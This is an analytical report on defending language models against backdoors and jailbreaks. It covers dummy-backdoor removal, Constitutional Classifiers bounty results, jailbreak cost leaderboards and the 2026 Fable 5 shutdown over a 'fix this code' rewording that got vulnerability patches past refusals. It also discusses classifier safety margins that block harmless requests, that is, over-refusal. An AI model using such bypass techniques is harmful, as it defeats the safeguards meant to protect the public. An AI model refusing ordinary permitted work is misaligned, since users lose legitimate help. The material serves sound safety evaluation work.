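Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers could plant backdoors of their own and then remove them, in the hope of removing an attacker's backdoors too. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, tried this on models with a backdoor that made them comply with harmful requests. They trained the model to comply whenever a made-up word appeared, then trained it to refuse when it saw the same word. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B complied with harmful requests that contained the attacker's trigger, which the defence did not use:

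| Attacker's trigger | No defence | Ordinary refusal training | Planting and removing a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random string | 84% | 58% | 1% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% | 88% | 7% |
| A type of sentence structure | 78% | 24% | 2% |

The method worked about as well on a Qwen and a Mistral model. In the first row, similarity between the two triggers may have helped. Before the researchers planted their own backdoor, their made-up word already set off the random-string backdoor on 33% of requests, compared with 5% of requests without a trigger. But the word had little effect on the models with the other two kinds of trigger, so similar wording cannot explain why the fix worked there.

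Removing the planted backdoor helped against the other only when both caused the same kind of behaviour. When the planted backdoor made the model insult the user with a fixed phrase, removing it barely affected a backdoor for harmful requests. A developer therefore has to guess what the attacker wanted the model to do, but doesn't have to guess which trigger the attacker chose.

Iwahana and colleagues found that different backdoor triggers for harmful compliance changed the model's activations in similar directions. In a small comparison, adversarial suffixes produced a less similar change, even when the answers were nearly the same. This suggests that the backdoors had more in common with each other than with this type of jailbreak, so a fix for backdoors might not cover adversarial suffixes, or the reverse.

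The researchers counted an attack as successful whenever the answer lacked a standard refusal phrase, so a model that refused more often would score well. They measured usefulness on general prompts, where Llama and Qwen did about as well as before and Mistral did somewhat worse. Such prompts may not reveal extra refusals on sensitive but harmless subjects. The researchers also did not test an attacker who knew about the defence and designed a backdoor that worked differently inside the model.

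### Triggers that survive a fix

Even when a fix stops a trigger completely, other inputs may still activate the same backdoor. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with image classifiers in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*. They compared the network's activations on images with and without the original trigger to find the direction in which the trigger shifted the activations. They then searched for other small changes to an image that shifted the activations in that direction and produced the attacker's chosen label. After defences had reduced the original trigger's success rate to the level of random guessing, these alternative triggers still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

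The search computes a separate change for each image, and attackers can often fool even a clean network that way. Some of the 90% may therefore reflect ordinary fragility instead of a surviving backdoor. The researchers check for this by testing whether the changes follow the backdoor's direction, but a network might use the same direction to recognise genuine images with that label.

The result is still a reason to be careful with the language model experiments, which mostly tested a fix on triggers the researchers had planted. Searching the repaired model again would be a harder test, because it could find triggers that nobody planted.

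### A jailbreak that nobody may have fixed

A jailbreak may still work on a newer model because the developer never patched it, so its success is not necessarily evidence that patches fail to generalise. In May 2026, in *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine of FAR.AI, an organisation that tests AI safeguards, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek whose weights anyone can download. They asked it for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism.

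The model refused every direct request, but it complied with every request when testers added a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2. The testers did not change the jailbreak's text, and using it took about 15 minutes. Two other attacks, which took 45 and 150 minutes of work, succeeded on 99.6% of requests.

Struppek and colleagues conclude that updates to the model's safeguards, "if any", had failed to address the known jailbreak. To distinguish a missing fix from a narrow one, a tester needs to try both the original text and altered versions:

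| Original text | Altered versions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Work | No fix, an ineffective fix, or one that later training undid |
| Blocked | Work | A fix that does not generalise |
| Blocked | Blocked | A fix that covers at least the versions tested |

For the original text, DeepSeek-V4-Pro belongs in the top row. Even the narrowest fix, a block on that exact text, would have stopped the attack. This suggests that the developer did not effectively fix a public jailbreak, but it provides very little evidence about whether an effective fix would have also stopped unseen attacks.

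The researchers ran their tests through DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could have added a filter without retraining the model. The company cannot add one to copies that people have already downloaded. Any fix for those copies has to be in the model before release, so a universal jailbreak found later will keep working on them.

Other developers' safeguards resisted attacks better in FAR.AI's tests. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models in July varied more than a hundredfold. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak that cost less than an estimated $14,000.

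### Blocking a string or a class

Blocking an exact string is quick and easy and almost never affects harmless users, but an attacker can get around it by changing a few words. Blocking a whole class of similar prompts stops more attacks but also blocks some harmless requests.

In a hypothetical example, a service receives a million harmless prompts a day and 1,000 attacks based on one jailbreak, of which 300 use the original text and 700 use altered versions. A string filter blocks only the original text. A class filter blocks 95% of both kinds of attack, but also 0.1% of harmless prompts.

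| | String filter | Class filter |
|---|---|---|
| Original attacks stopped, out of 300 | 300 | 285 |
| Altered attacks stopped, out of 700 | 0 | 665 |
| Total attacks stopped, out of 1,000 | 300 | 950 |
| Harmless prompts blocked, out of 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The class filter stops 650 more attacks but also blocks 1,000 harmless prompts, about 1.5 for each extra attack stopped. Its false alarm rate is only 0.1%, but harmless prompts are so much more common than attacks that they make up more than half of what it blocks. At a false alarm rate of 0.8%, the lowest that Huang and colleagues measured, the filter would block 8,000 harmless prompts, about 12 for each extra attack stopped.

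Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm each attack could do. Refusing twelve questions may be justified to stop one attempt to make a nerve agent, but not to stop one insulting poem. Peng and colleagues note that developers can respond after the fact when each failure does little damage or an attacker needs a long series of answers. If one answer could cause a disaster, the developer has to block the whole class of attacks before seeing an example.

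The string filter also stops fewer attacks once attackers learn about it. If they all switch to altered versions, it stops none of the 1,000 attacks, while the class filter still stops 950, provided the new versions resemble those it already detects. A developer can use both, blocking the known text immediately while training and testing a broader filter.

An average false alarm rate can also obscure frequent refusals for a few users, because the harmless prompts most likely to be caught are those that resemble the attack. The past-tense fix for GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, made the model refuse more borderline but harmless requests. In the invented example, suppose 2,000 of the million harmless prompts come from novelists whose plots resemble the jailbreak, and all 1,000 false alarms fall on those prompts. The filter's overall false alarm rate is still 0.1%, but it refuses half of the novelists'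 prompts.

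## Red-teaming Constitutional Classifiers for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters meant to block a whole class of requests, even when someone uses an attack that nobody has tried. Anthropic has repeatedly offered outsiders money to find a universal jailbreak that gets past the filters. Whether the outsiders succeeded depends partly on how "universal" is defined.

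### Why Anthropic tests for universal jailbreaks

In its 2025 study, Anthropic was mainly concerned about people without scientific training who want to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic argues that a model would help such a person substantially only if it answered the great majority of their questions reliably and in detail, because they could not check the answers themselves. A jailbreak that produces one answer is therefore much less useful to them than one that works throughout the project.

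Anthropic assumes, based on the most successful participant in its tests, that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a project. The chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps of a ten-step project would then be 0.6%. Anthropic presents this as an illustration, since real steps are neither independent nor equally hard. An attacker who already knew how to do nine of the ten steps would need only a narrow jailbreak for the tenth.

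To build the classifiers, Anthropic writes a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. It allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. A language model then writes many example prompts and answers for each category, and Anthropic adds translations and versions in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic trains both classifiers on these examples. The one that checks answers can stop the model partway through writing. Unlike the filters in *Rapid Response*, which learned from observed jailbreaks, these classifiers start from a description of the forbidden content.

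### The 2025 bounty programme

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype that protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and offered up to $15,000 for a single method that got the model to answer ten prohibited questions. About 183 people actively participated, spending more than 3,000 hours over two months. An automatic judge compared each answer with those of a model without safeguards, and counted the answer as a success if it scored at least half as high for harmful detail.

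None of the 113 reports participants submitted answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When Anthropic required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

At the lower standard, which required at least half the detail, more than 30 reports included an answer to the easiest question and four included an answer to the hardest. At least one prompt therefore worked on each question, so Union Coverage across all participants was 100%. A group that pooled its methods could have obtained answers to all ten questions at this standard, although no single method did.

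The scores probably exaggerate how useful the answers were. Anthropic found that the most successful participants mainly exploited the grading, for instance by making the question more innocent or the answer very long. When it ran a sample of the participants' prompts on a model with no safety training, only about 16% succeeded. Many had apparently changed the question so much that even a fully compliant model would not have given a harmful answer.

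The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which makes its resistance to jailbreaks less impressive. Anthropic then built a version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. On 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts, this version reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. However, this test did not include human attackers, who can adapt their prompts to the filter.

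### The public demonstration

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude protected by the classifiers. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and held more than 300,000 chats.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that only one of the four had used a universal jailbreak. A second case was borderline, because the participant had to supply parts of the answer to the last question and substantially change the prompt for some of the others. The other two participants passed with methods that Anthropic did not consider universal.

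Participants had some advantages over real attackers. An automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, while someone trying to make a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally update them after seeing an attack.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later stated that the bounty programme had found one universal jailbreak. This probably refers to the public demonstration, since the study of the original programme reports none.

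### The 2026 successor

Further testing showed that attackers could make harmful content look harmless to a classifier that saw only one side of the conversation. Anthropic therefore developed an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. It worked better but used 50% more compute.

The final version, Constitutional Classifiers++, reduces the compute needed by first checking every conversation with a probe. The probe passes the most suspicious conversations, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. In one month of real use, it refused 0.05% of queries. It adds only about 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

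Anthropic had human attackers test four systems on eight target questions. It defined a "high-risk vulnerability" as an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight | Refusals in real use | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
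| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two exchange classifiers, the cheaper one first | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe followed by an exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The zero in the third row covers only attacks from the bounty programme. Experts working outside it found universal jailbreaks for that system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The final system could also have universal jailbreaks that participants missed in about 1,736 hours of attacks. The one high-risk vulnerability they found took 30 hours to find.

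The final system also had the fewest attempts. If attackers had found weaknesses in it at the same rate as in the first system, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities and 1.1 attacks that answered all eight questions. If each discovery were an independent random event, there would be a 12% chance of finding at most one high-risk vulnerability and a 32% chance of finding no attack that answered all eight. The absence of a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that the final system is more robust, though it may well be. In the system's favour, Anthropic had increased the rewards for universal jailbreaks and given participants sample questions, which should have made such attacks more likely.

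### How the threshold changes the verdict

Anthropic's 2025 study defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on the "vast majority" of queries in a domain, while the 2026 paper requires only a majority. In both tests, however, Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal only if it got answers to every question on the list. The one high-risk vulnerability in the final system got answers to at least six of the eight questions, so it would be universal under the 2026 paper's written definition.

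The length of the list matters too. Suppose that one method works on 80% of all relevant requests and another on 50%, and that testers choose requests independently at random. The table shows how likely each method is to pass four different tests:

| Required result | Method that works on 80% | Method that works on 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All of 10 requests | 11% | 0.1% |
| All of 8 requests | 17% | 0.4% |
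| More than 5 of 8 requests | 80% | 14% |
| At least 75% of 72 requests | 88% | Less than 0.01% |

A test that requires a method to work on every request will usually reject one that works on 80% of them, although an attacker would find that method very useful. Lowering the threshold on a short list of requests fixes this but also passes some methods that work only half the time. A list of 72 requests distinguishes the two much better. In Anthropic's tests, participants also knew the target questions and could tailor their methods to them, so a method that passed might do worse on other questions.

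The amount of detail required in the answers can also affect whether a jailbreak counts as universal, because some jailbreaks make the model less capable. When Anthropic tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4 with difficult but harmless science questions, accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with the other. A user might therefore get an answer to every question but be unable to rely on those answers.

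Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that a rating system from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, covers capability gains and ease of use as well as breadth, as Anthropic's draft scale does.

### The cost of finding a universal jailbreak

Another way to measure robustness is to estimate how much an attacker would have to spend. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) did this for four leading models in July 2026, in FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*. They broke known jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks, such as role-play or a false claim of authority, which can form more than 100 million valid combinations. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer.

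The requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. In each domain, a combination had to succeed on at least half of eight requests, then at least half of another 24. The researchers tested the combinations that passed both rounds on all 72 requests in that domain and called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75%.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert choices | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
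|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

These tests confirmed universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not for the other two models. The prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating the cost of a real attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the $58 attack on Grok as working in every domain. In the technical report, however, the price is for a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and jailbreaks found by random search tended to work in only one.

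The automatic judges probably caused the researchers to undercount universal jailbreaks. Compared with human reviewers, the judges missed 23.6% of successful answers and wrongly accepted 2.3% of failures. If these errors were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 76%, and one that worked on 90% would score about 69% and miss the 75% threshold. In biology, where the judges missed about a third of successes, even a perfect jailbreak would fall short. The errors cannot be quite that even, because ten jailbreaks passed the biology test on the earlier Grok 4.3. Still, a jailbreak may need a true success rate much closer to 100% to score 75%.

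The leaderboard also leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which can be particularly effective against the strongest safeguards but cost more to run. It also excludes narrow jailbreaks, the kind at issue in the June 2026 shutdown of Claude Fable 5.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, measures the difficulty of finding a universal jailbreak by expert time instead of money. The Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but finding one for biological misuse took about 40 times as long on one model as on another released six months earlier.

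In the Institute's tests, Davies found that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose similarly, from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. Getting past the safeguards against biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, so strong safeguards in one domain do not imply strong safeguards elsewhere. More capable models were not much harder to jailbreak, and capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies attributes the improvements to developers' work on safeguards.

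### What random testing can establish

The formula for repeated attempts also applies to random testing. If a share *p* of all test prompts makes a model fail, *n* random tests will find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If 2% of prompts cause a failure, 300 tests have about a 99.8% chance of finding one. If only one prompt in a million does, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance, and a 95% chance takes roughly three million tests. At that rate, a service that answers a billion similar prompts a day would still fail about 1,000 times a day.

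The same formula helps interpret FAR.AI's zeros. If 0.3% of the combinations had been universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5, 1,000 random tests would have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The true share is therefore probably below 0.3%. But 0.3% of 100 million combinations is 300,000, so many universal jailbreaks could exist without the random search finding any.

Real attackers start with prompts that have worked before, keep the parts that help and change the rest, rather than choosing prompts at random. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations of building blocks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert knew which building blocks tended to work but had not tailored the combinations to either model, so an attacker who focused on a single model might do better.

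*p* therefore depends on who chooses the prompts, and a test on random prompts can greatly underestimate how often a skilled attacker will succeed. Testing on fixed lists of old attacks also overstates robustness, because developers often block those exact prompts while attackers adapt the ideas behind them.

### Forecasting rare failures

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the small chance that a failed prompt will work on another attempt to predict failures that a test is too small to observe. They call the chance that a given prompt produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. If *n* prompts have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one failure is:

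1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This total can be high even if no single prompt is likely to work. It often depends mostly on the few most dangerous prompts, so Jones and colleagues try to predict how dangerous the worst prompt will be in a much larger set. They convert each elicitation probability to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with *p*. A branch of statistics called extreme value theory suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern:

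log(share of prompts that score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The researchers estimate the constants *a* and *b* from the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of *n* prompts, they set the share to 1/n and solve for ψ.

This means each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent of the worst prompt's probability by the same proportion. For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. Shrinking it by another third gives about 10⁻²·⁷, or one in 460, for the worst prompt in 10,000. Another third gives about one in 60 for the worst in 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts would probably see no failures, but its results would be enough to predict that some prompts in a larger set will work fairly often.

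Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the worst prompt in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, while a simpler statistical method was too low in 72%. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they make a model look safer than it is.

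Some forecasts were off by an average factor of about 50. In most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller and more realistic test, they sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key term. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time.

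When harmful answers are rare, estimating how often a model gives them requires sampling many full answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number needed with importance sampling. The researchers steer the model towards harmful behaviour so that harmful answers appear more often, then correct for the steering to estimate how often they would appear normally.

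The forecasts assume that future prompts will come from the same source as the test prompts. This may be reasonable for ordinary users, whose past prompts a developer can sample, but it is much less reasonable for attackers, who can change their prompts in response to the model. Jones and colleagues did not test how accurate the forecasts are when attackers do this.

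## The Fable 5 shutdown and the dispute over a narrow jailbreak

In June 2026, the US government for the first time restricted access to a leading AI model because of a reported jailbreak. The developer, Anthropic, said the jailbreak was too narrow to justify the restriction. Government officials thought any way around the safeguards of such a capable model was serious.

### From release to return

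Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, which is unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can exploit) and combining them into attacks. Anthropic offered Mythos only to selected organisations, through a programme called Glasswing. Fable was for the general public and had much stronger safeguards.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to make Fable reveal vulnerabilities, and Amazon told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that the finding reached the government almost by accident. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, but added that the cyber abilities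 of all the leading models worried him. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Accounts of the next day differ. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. An official said the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. Politico described the controls as "a last resort", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

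The Commerce Department's directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred foreign nationals from using either model, whether they were abroad or in the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening.

Talks in Washington ended on 16 June without an agreement. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

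The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the controls. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for them before Fable came out. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* adds that officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House never mentioned this when they discussed the jailbreak. The shutdown therefore doesn't reliably show how dangerous officials thought the jailbreak was by itself.

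### "Fix this code"

The most detailed public description of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert whom Anthropic asked to review it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. Fable refused when they asked it to "review the code for security issues" but wrote patches when they asked it to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the patches.

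Kahn (2026) explains in *‘Fix this code’* why this could also help an attacker. The model has to find a vulnerability before repairing it, so the repair shows where the vulnerability is. Someone could run the request on a program that other people use and then attack the flaw instead of reporting it.

Moussouris argues that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and she does not consider this a bypass. Defenders need a model that can find a flaw, fix it and test the fix, and she thinks removing that ability would make the model worse at repairing code.

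Anthropic gave Moussouris Amazon's report, but Willison (2026) quotes an Atlantic article in which she says the company was not paying her. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter calling for an end to the controls. Moussouris, who also signed, says the others had not read the report. Their support is good evidence that defenders value such models, but it does not independently confirm her reading of the report.

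### How serious the finding was

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the finding "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". It said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic later named Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 among those models. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, but every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

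Anthropic also argued that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak. Its strategy was to ensure that any jailbreak would either be narrow or take a lot of resources to find, and to monitor use so it could stop attacks quickly. It had begun keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to support this monitoring. If one narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, Anthropic said, developers would have to stop releasing new models almost entirely.

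David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science advisers, gave the administration's side on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said the safeguards were what separated a consumer product from Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities. Because Anthropic had itself wanted Mythos regulated as a cyberweapon, Sacks found it hard to see a bypass as anything but serious. He said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model.

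Someone who holds this view can also answer Anthropic's comparison with other models. An administration official told Axios that the government did not consider those models national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos. GPT-5.5 might find the same minor flaw, but getting past its safeguards would not give an attacker access to Mythos's abilities.

A commenter on *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, argued that the demonstration mattered because it showed that the safeguards had failed, regardless of what the model found. An attacker could have used the same technique to find vulnerabilities that other models would miss, unless the safeguards could distinguish minor or already known vulnerabilities from others.

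The commenter thought it very implausible that safeguards could do this, but Anthropic aims for something similar. It wants Fable's classifiers to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, while often letting it find easier ones. This is difficult because the request "fix this code" looks the same whether the flaw is easy or hard to spot, so a classifier would have to judge the difficulty from the code or from the model's answer.

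Testers could settle much of this dispute by giving Fable code with flaws that weaker models miss and asking it to fix them. If it succeeded, the technique would give attackers help they could not get from those models. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the comparisons it describes used the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Those comparisons are good evidence that the answers in the report did little harm, but weaker evidence that the technique could not do more.

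Another commenter questioned Anthropic's focus on universal jailbreaks, since an attacker could write a jailbreak for one target and switch to another jailbreak when it stopped working. Ten narrow prompts can together unlock ten requests, although finding them all takes more work than finding one universal prompt. The UK AI Security Institute had also partly bypassed the safeguards before release. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent. Anthropic did not count this jailbreak as universal.

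### What the government wanted fixed

Sacks said the government would lift the controls once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. But Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials were insisting on safeguards nobody could bypass. An Axios report that Willison quotes also gave such safeguards as one option, but noted that they might be impossible. A source told Axios that the solution might otherwise simply be for Anthropic to change its attitude so that officials no longer felt dismissed.

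Mowshowitz pointed out that the first two demands are very different. Anthropic could probably block one known technique within days, even if it thought the fix pointless, but it could never promise that nobody would find another. Mowshowitz also objected to Sacks's claim that Anthropic had a responsibility to patch the vulnerability, because it implied that developers must patch every flaw, however small, even though no usable language model is free of flaws.

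A theoretical result also rules out any guarantee that nobody will ever jailbreak a model. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Vassilev, who led the writing of the US taxonomy of attacks, published the proof in June 2026. The proof does not show how long an attacker would need to find a successful prompt or how many requests that prompt would unlock, so a government could still reasonably require that finding one be slow and expensive.

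### General across code, narrow across tasks

The two sides could agree on what the jailbreak did and still disagree about whether it was narrow, because universality depends on which requests are tested. Suppose a tester tries "fix this code" on ten programs and the model reveals vulnerabilities in all of them. The tester also wants nine other kinds of help with each program, such as writing malware to attack it, and the technique unlocks none of these. The technique works on every request if the test covers only finding vulnerabilities, but on a tenth of them if it covers all ten kinds of help.

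| What the tester counts | Successes | Universality |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in which it reveals vulnerabilities | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| Kinds of task it unlocks | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| Combinations of program and task | 10 of 100 | 10% |

All three figures are correct. Anthropic defines a narrow jailbreak by kinds of behaviour, so its definition corresponds to the second row. The first row matters more to someone worried about attacks on banks or power companies, because an attacker who can find flaws in any program may be able to get the other kinds of help elsewhere. The first row's perfect score is invented, since neither Anthropic nor Moussouris reports how many programs Amazon tested or how often the technique worked.

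Under CNAS's definitions, a jailbreak is universal if the same added text works across many different requests, and non-universal if it works for only one or a few prompts. These definitions also leave it unclear whether "Fix this code" is universal, because it could work on any number of prompts, each containing different code, but all of them would ask for the same kind of help.

It is also unclear whether the technique was a jailbreak. A typical jailbreak adds text to a request, whereas Amazon's researchers replaced one request with another. A patch partly fulfils the original request because it shows where the code was insecure, but a jailbreak also has to get the model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. Anthropic's published policy classes fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities as benign, and finding vulnerabilities that other models can find as low-risk.

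The code that demonstrated an exploit is harder for Anthropic to dismiss, because the same policy says Fable should not generate exploits automatically. Anthropic nevertheless described everything in the report as routine defensive work. The code may be both an exploit and routine defensive work, because a tester checking a patch often needs a script that exploits the flaw in the old code and fails on the new code. An attacker could use that script on any computer still running the old code.

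### The safety margin

Fable refused the first request partly because Anthropic had made its classifiers unusually cautious. Anthropic deliberately has them block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. One commenter on Mowshowitz's post said that a question about placebos had made the service switch to a weaker model.

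As a simplified example, suppose a classifier estimates the probability that a request is harmful. Without a margin it blocks anything above 50%, and with a margin it blocks anything above 5%. If rewording a request lowers the estimate from 10% to 4%, the request gets through, but a classifier without a margin would have allowed the original. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. If rewording a malware request lowers the estimate from 90% to 4%, the classifier allows a request that it should have blocked even without a margin. Anthropic would call that jailbreak narrow or universal, depending on how many harmful behaviours it unlocked. Anthropic considered every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June to be minor.

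A larger margin should therefore produce more minor jailbreaks, because the classifiers block more harmless requests that a rewording could get through. Simply counting jailbreaks would make a cautious developer look worse than a careless one. But the developer decides where the margin ends and has an obvious interest in calling a jailbreak minor. Outsiders can check that claim only if they know what the classifiers are supposed to block.

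Anthropic published a list in early July that makes this easier. It divides cyber requests into four categories:

- **Prohibited use**, such as ransomware, which the classifiers should always block.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as developing exploits or testing a company's defences by breaking in. Security professionals do this every day, but Anthropic blocks it until it has better ways to verify who is asking.
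- **Low-risk dual use**, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction as part of the margin.
- **Benign use**, such as debugging, which the classifiers block only by mistake.

### The new classifier

While the models were offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. In the rest, Anthropic says, the model may give some information, but too little to help an attacker. Researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

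The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic does not say how many more, so readers cannot calculate how many legitimate users the classifier inconveniences for each attack it stops.

Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. The extra false alarms support the second prediction. The first is harder to judge because the 99% figure is for the specific technique in Amazon's report, and Anthropic gives no figure for other ways of asking for a repair. Programmers ask for repairs all the time and in many ways, so a classifier that caught all these requests would make Fable nearly useless for maintaining software.

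When the classifier blocks a request, the service passes it to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found in tests that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable did in the report. The fix may therefore make little difference to what an attacker can learn about those vulnerabilities. It could matter a great deal for vulnerabilities that only Fable can find, but the published evidence does not show whether the original technique revealed any.

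### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The dispute lasted more than two weeks partly because there was no agreed way to measure how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (none, or "informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

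The level depends on scores on four axes:

| Axis | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets, tasks or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
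| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

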